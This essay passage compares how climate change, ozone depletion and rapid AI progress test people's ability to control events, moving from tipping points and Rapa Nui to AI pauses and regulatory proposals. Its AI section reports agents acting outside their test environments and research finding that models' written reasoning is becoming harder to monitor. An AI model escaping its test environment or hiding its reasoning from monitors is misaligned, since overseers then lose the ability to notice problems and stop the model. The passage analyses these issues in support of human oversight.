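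If 2°C of warming triggers feedbacks that add 0.47°C, and that extra warming is amplified in the same proportion, the total settles at about 2.6°C. Warming would run away only if the feedbacks from 2°C added at least another 2°C. The 0.47°C figure covers only this century, so later feedbacks could add more, and the extra warming might cross further thresholds. But 0.47°C is far below 2°C, and climate projections already include some of these feedbacks.

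The 2022 assessment supports a similar conclusion. It estimates that ice sheets, glaciers and thawing soils with thresholds of 2°C or less would together add roughly 0.3°C of global warming over centuries or millennia. A collapse of deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas would temporarily cool the planet. Armstrong McKay concluded that tipping points at these temperatures would not set off runaway warming, and that peak warming still depends mostly on emissions. The climate scientist Richard Betts had made a related criticism in 2018, stressing that the 2°C threshold was uncertain and that the feedbacks would take centuries or longer to take full effect.

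The hypothesis has returned in more cautious forms. In *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026), William Ripple and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the thresholds is a reason to avoid approaching them. According to CBS News, an October 2026 report on the state of the climate in the journal *BioScience* again described a path on which tipping points push warming beyond human control. The argument for caution is reasonable because nobody can rule out feedbacks that the models miss, but it is not evidence that 2°C is the point of no return.

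The case for abrupt, irreversible change is stronger at much higher temperatures. In one model, the low clouds that shade tropical oceans break up beyond about 6°C of warming. If that is right, it would be a global tipping point, though current policies are very unlikely to cause that much warming this century.

### What planetary boundaries measure

Crossing a "planetary boundary" is not the same as passing a tipping point, though newspapers sometimes report it that way. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the boundaries in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, species loss, freshwater use and fertiliser pollution. For each, they chose something to measure and a limit meant to keep the planet close to the conditions of the past 10,000 years, when farming and cities developed.

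Each planetary boundary is set at the cautious end of a zone of rising risk. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the zone ends at 450. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and reached about 426 in 2025. No part of the climate is known to have tipped as it passed 350. Katherine Richardson, who led a 2023 update that counted six boundaries as crossed, compares them with blood pressure, since a high reading raises the risk of a heart attack without making one certain. A 2025 review added ocean acidification, raising the count to seven.

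Some of the boundaries probably have no global threshold. Linus Blomqvist, one of Brook's co-authors, and two colleagues argued in 2012 that six of the nine have none, including fresh water and land use. Human water use exceeds the sustainable supply by about 458 cubic kilometres a year, but that total adds up regional shortages, such as those around the Ganges and the Indus. A dry river basin in India does not dry out one in Canada. The freshwater boundary is a useful warning about total water use, but passing it does not start a change that continues by itself.

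People can also reverse dangerous environmental change. Ozone over Antarctica thinned severely in the 1980s, and it has been recovering since countries phased out the chemicals responsible.

### Rapa Nui

People who expect environmental damage to end in social collapse often cite Rapa Nui (Easter Island), a small, remote Pacific island. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond described how its people cut down their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and then fell into hunger and war. In his account, the population had fallen from perhaps 15,000 or more to around 3,000 by the time the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

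In 2024, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested this story in *Nature* with the DNA of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. People from a small population are more likely to inherit identical stretches of DNA from recent shared ancestors, so researchers can estimate past population sizes from the number and length of those stretches. A simulated fall from 15,000 to 3,000 people in the 1600s did not fit the genomes. They fitted a small population that grew steadily from the thirteenth century until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru took away a large part of it and disease killed many of the rest. By 1877 only about 110 people remained.

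In another 2024 study, Dylan Davis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by using satellite images to map the gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes among stones that kept the soil moist. The gardens covered less than a square kilometre, at most a fifth of earlier estimates, and could have supported around 3,000 people, so the population probably never reached 15,000.

Fifteen genomes might not reveal a small or brief population decline, and evidence from one island cannot settle every other case, including the ancient states that Tainter studied. Settlers and the rats they brought destroyed the island's palm forest within a few centuries, and the palm is now extinct. But the islanders lived through this irreversible change without a population crash until outsiders caused one. An argument that environmental damage leads to social collapse therefore needs evidence that the damage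 caused the collapse, as well as evidence of the damage.

### How to recognise a chain reaction

Environmental stress is most threatening if one change sets off others. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) assessed about 20 links between systems that can tip, and found that most of these links make the affected system less stable. The Atlantic circulation is involved in 45 percent of them.

The speed of such a chain depends on its slowest link. Reefs and the mixing of the Labrador Sea can change within a decade, and the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon within several decades to a few centuries. These changes are abrupt relative to a human life or to the institutions that have to respond. Ice sheets take at least centuries to collapse, so a chain that includes their full collapse cannot play out in a lifetime, although people alive now may start it. Whether people could still steer events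 after that is a separate question.

A chain of changes can also stop where one has too little effect on the next. Greenland's ice sheet lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, or roughly 6,000 cubic metres of water a second. If the whole sheet melted in 1,000 years, the fastest case in the assessment, the average would be about 80,000 cubic metres a second. That is small next to the 17 million that the Atlantic circulation moves, but it could matter a great deal because the meltwater is fresh and enters the ocean near the places where salty water has to sink. A weaker circulation, however, would cool Greenland and slow the melting.

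*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions (2025)*, a review of the methods, distinguishes two kinds of cascade that look alike. In a domino cascade, the first system to tip pushes the second over its threshold, while in a two-phase cascade the second tips only after further outside pressure. If warming continues throughout, two systems may reach their own thresholds one after the other, so the order alone doesn't show that the first caused the second to tip.

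Better evidence would be a second system that changed more than its own warming could explain, after the delay that physics predicts. For Greenland and the Atlantic, researchers would look for meltwater reaching the areas where seawater sinks, and for mixing that weakened as the meltwater diluted the salt. They would then run their models without the meltwater to see whether the weakening disappeared. A system that kept changing after global temperatures had stopped rising would be even stronger evidence.

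In the distant past, weakening of the Atlantic circulation caused collapses of the West African monsoon, so one large system can disrupt another. Instruments moored across the Atlantic have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. Indirect evidence suggests that it has weakened by about 15 percent over the past half-century, but this apparent weakening could still be natural variation.

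## Whether rapid change puts events beyond human control

Supporters of the singularity thesis often assume that speed alone would make people lose their influence over events.

Controlling a process means foreseeing roughly what it will do, steering it in the direction people intend, and reversing what it has already done. Any of the three can fail while the others remain possible. A pilot landing in gusty wind cannot foresee the next gust but can correct for it. A demolition crew knows how a building will fall and can call off the job until the last moment, but cannot put the building back up. South Korea's government has known for years that the country's birth rate is very low, and since 2006 it has spent the equivalent of more than $200 billion trying to raise it, yet the average number of children per woman fell from about 1.1 to 0.75 in 2024. The decline was gradual, and families could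 reverse it by having more children, but the government has not been able to steer it.

The singularity thesis concerns whether people can control events. Being unable to predict events beyond some point, or to reverse the loss of an ice sheet, does not prove that people have lost control. Both limits make control harder, though, because people do not know how to avoid dangers they cannot foresee and have only one chance to avoid mistakes they cannot reverse.

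### How far a process gets before people respond

Five years is a fairly short response time for a new law or treaty. In that time, something that doubles every three years grows about threefold (2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2), and something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). To keep either below a dangerous level, people have to start responding by the time the slower one reaches about a third of that level, or the faster one about a thousandth.

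| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Latest point to start a five-year response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 years | 1.02-fold | 1.1-fold | 91 percent of the dangerous level |
| 3 years | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 31 percent |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1,024-fold | 0.1 percent |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | about 7,000-fold | 0.014 percent |

The 4.7-month doubling time in the table comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task the best AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled that often since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months, which would mean 180-fold growth in five years. Anyone who planned a response around the November 2025 estimate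 therefore had less time than they expected, and the models released after February improved faster still.

Few people would expect such a trend to last five years, and a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The newest models were also near the limit of what the test could measure, and AISI warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure. But the arithmetic explains why Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready.

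Response times can also shrink, sometimes enormously, when people decide in advance how to respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within a few minutes, partly because computer programs were trading with one another much faster than people could follow. An automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange, set beforehand by people who had time to think, then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and within half an hour they had recovered most of the sudden loss.

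A prepared response needs a signal to trigger it, and a sudden fall in prices is an unusually clear signal. The rule also stopped everyone on the exchange at once, so no trader lost an advantage by stopping.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but people often can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

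Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Over decades, evidence built up that small amounts of lead harm children, but by then car makers had designed their engines around the fuel. Governments began to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol remained within human control throughout, although ending its use in cars took almost a century.

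Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended technologies that are cheap to correct, with short lead times and several alternatives kept in use, so that a mistake does little damage. Von Neumann gave similar advice in 1955, recommending a long run of small, correct decisions.

Fast growth makes a technology harder to control, because it can go from too new to judge to too established to change in the time regulators take to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had hardly covered. The law came into force in August 2024.

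Software is in some ways easier to correct than engines and refineries. A company can withdraw an AI model from its own servers in a day, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to copy. How quickly AI becomes hard to change therefore depends partly on choices developers make before release.

### Ellul and Winner on autonomous technology

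The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant every method people adopt for its efficiency, in administration and propaganda as well as engineering. He argued that technique had become autonomous. When several methods are available, people adopt the most efficient one, so the choice is automatic and their other values hardly matter. He also proposed two laws, that technical progress is irreversible within a civilisation and that it grows geometrically, because methods from one field make new ones possible in others. Kurzweil later described much the same feedback and welcomed it.

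Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, shared the worry but was less fatalistic. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that people drift into dependence on large technical systems whose effects nobody chose. They then adjust their goals to suit the systems, a process he called reverse adaptation. In a town built around cars, for example, residents need cars and come to see owning one as part of a good life. Winner read *Frankenstein* as the story of an inventor who abandons his creation without considering what place it could have in the world. He proposed occasionally disconnecting parts of a technical system for a while to find out how much people depend on it and whether they still want it.

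Neither argument depends on the speed of change. If Ellul and Winner are right, people can lose control of a technology that changes slowly, and slowing technological change would not be enough to restore control.

Ellul's claim is hard to test, because he could say that any technology people gave up had lost to a more efficient one. But his account does include a definite cause, which is competition. People adopt the most efficient method partly because those who refuse it lose out to those who don't. People can sometimes agree to change the terms on which they compete.

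### The ozone layer

People can sometimes change a dangerous trend without central control. Birth rates fell without the "peoplo-stat" von Foerster proposed because many couples wanted fewer children and gained the means to limit their families. Ozone depletion was harder to stop because consumers had no private reason to choose a refrigerator that spared the ozone layer.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs. They strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, eventually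 requiring rich countries to stop producing these CFCs by 1996. The world has now phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066.

Scientists only partly foresaw the damage to the ozone layer and had expected a much smaller loss. People still brought the problem under control within a few years of a clear warning. The damage will take about 80 years to reverse because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years.

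The treaty also dealt with competition, since a country that banned CFCs alone would have risked losing business to countries that did not. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Chemical companies hurried to develop replacements because governments were about to restrict the originals. Ellul might reply that a better technique simply replaced a worse one, but people had changed which method was profitable, which he thought they could no longer do.

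Conditions for phasing out CFCs were unusually favourable because a few companies made most of them and could sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users and are much harder to replace.

### Warming and sea level after net zero

Emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60 percent since governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. That is only about 1.5 percent a year, so if a response takes five years, emissions grow by about 8 percent in that time. People have had plenty of time to respond, so the speed of change cannot explain why they have not cut emissions. Each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with every other country, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to the rest.

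People can still influence how much the climate warms. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that if carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero, meaning that people removed as much as they emitted, the warming caused by carbon dioxide would roughly stop. The change over the following decades would probably be less than 0.3°C in either direction. Many people assume that much more warming is unavoidable because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. The ocean does take up less heat as it warms, which on its own would raise air temperatures, but the ocean and land also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect and nearly cancels that rise. Later studies broadly support this for the first half-century, but their results for the centuries after it are less certain. Other greenhouse gases would also have to fall for total warming to stop.

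Peak warming therefore depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before net zero. Each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. A ten-year delay at the present 42 billion tonnes a year adds about 0.19°C. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero over 30 years, they would total 630 billion tonnes and add about 0.28°C.

Reversing that warming would be much harder. To cool the planet by 0.1°C, people would have to remove about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. They now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by growing forests. At that rate it would take 110 years, even if emissions had already stopped.

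Sea level will keep rising after temperatures level off because heat will continue to spread into the deep ocean, causing it to expand, and ice sheets respond slowly to warming. The IPCC estimated a rise of 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 metres at 2°C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. People can no longer stop the sea from rising, but they can still affect how far it rises.

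### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted outside their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its work.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards, and that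 it would now train its frontier models without live internet access. The company has built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider reports that if this system fails, the models stop too.

The pauses are good evidence that people can still direct AI development. OpenAI noticed a problem, stopped its most valuable work within days and changed how it trains its models. However, the September pause lasted only eleven days, during which the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 6 percent at METR's doubling time. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart.

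A switch that works in 35 seconds helps only after someone, or a monitoring system, has noticed a reason to use it. Developers usually have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. In tests of new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the AISI team had expected. AISI had warned of this in May, in a report that drew partly on 25 expert interviews and is summarised in its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said one reason is that advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

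The AISI finding is about oversight tools and does not establish that today's models are beyond control. But response time includes the time it takes to notice a problem. If noticing problems takes longer while AI's doubling time shrinks, a faster off-switch will not compensate for the delay.

### Proposals to slow AI down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that spending one or two extra years on this could greatly reduce the risk. In Collingridge's terms, he is assuming there is a period when people know enough about a technology to correct it and can still do so. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies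 in democratic countries agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules for the overall pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

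A minimum wait would set a lower limit on Ord's generation time, so growth could not become infinite at a finite date, but it could still be very fast. A 60-day wait permits at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait four. If each generation doubled the length of tasks that AI can complete, that length could grow 64-fold or 16-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at METR's recent rate. Building each model also takes time, so the real limits would be lower. Still, these figures support the claim by Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The speed limit would have little effect without Amodei's other rules.

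Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Unlike a speed limit, their proposal addresses the danger that people might be unable to oversee a far more intelligent machine even if they built it slowly. It requires an agreed way to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, which companies do not yet have.

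Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because scientists cannot reliably tell what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would carry on as before, now with official approval. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, and Amodei's plan would need better evaluation to solve it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until federal rules exist. A ban would remove the need to judge each model's safety, but someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent.

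### Speed or competition

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. President Trump refused a slowdown on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary.

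AI companies face the same pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI slowed down in August, days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

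A simple example shows how competition can remove control, whether AI doubles in capability every three months or every thirty years. Suppose there are two rival companies, and slowing down costs a company 4 units of profit but makes an accident less likely, which is worth 3 units to each of them. If both slow down, each gains 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. But whatever the other does, each company does better by 1 unit if it carries on, so both carry on and gain nothing, although both would have preferred that they both slow down.

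The speed of AI progress affects how easily the companies can escape this trap. Suppose they agree to stop, but one continues for three months before the others find out. At METR's doubling time it gains a lead of about 60 percent, but if AI doubled only every three years, the lead would be 6 percent. Companies gain more by cheating when change is faster, which makes agreements harder to keep. If embedded evaluators discovered the cheating within two weeks, the lead at METR's rate would be about 8 percent. This reduction is the best argument for Amodei's first step. It is also why it is worrying that, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

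An agreement might also weaken the benefits of competition, which Altman and Brockman write gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. If a few companies agreed to slow down and kept everyone else out, humans might keep control of AI while most people had no say in it.

Emissions grow slowly, yet people have not brought them down. The 2010 share crash happened far faster than people could react, but a rule that stopped every trader at once ended it. Two cases are weak evidence, but these suggest that competition makes events at least as hard to control as speed does, and AI development is both fast and competitive.

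A better test would be a pause by every leading developer, with outside evaluators checking compliance and measuring how well people could oversee the models before and after. If the companies complied and oversight improved, competition would have been the main obstacle. If they complied but oversight had not improved after a year or more, the difficulty would lie in the AI systems themselves. If they could not agree to a pause they all said they wanted, that would also point to competition.

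Incident records would provide evidence sooner if companies reported when each problem began, when someone noticed it, when they stopped it and when they fixed its cause. If the time from a problem's start to its fix were regularly longer than the time between new models, even at companies that had voluntarily slowed down, development would be moving faster than people could respond. If problems lasted longer mainly at companies trying to catch up with a rival, competition would be the more likely cause.
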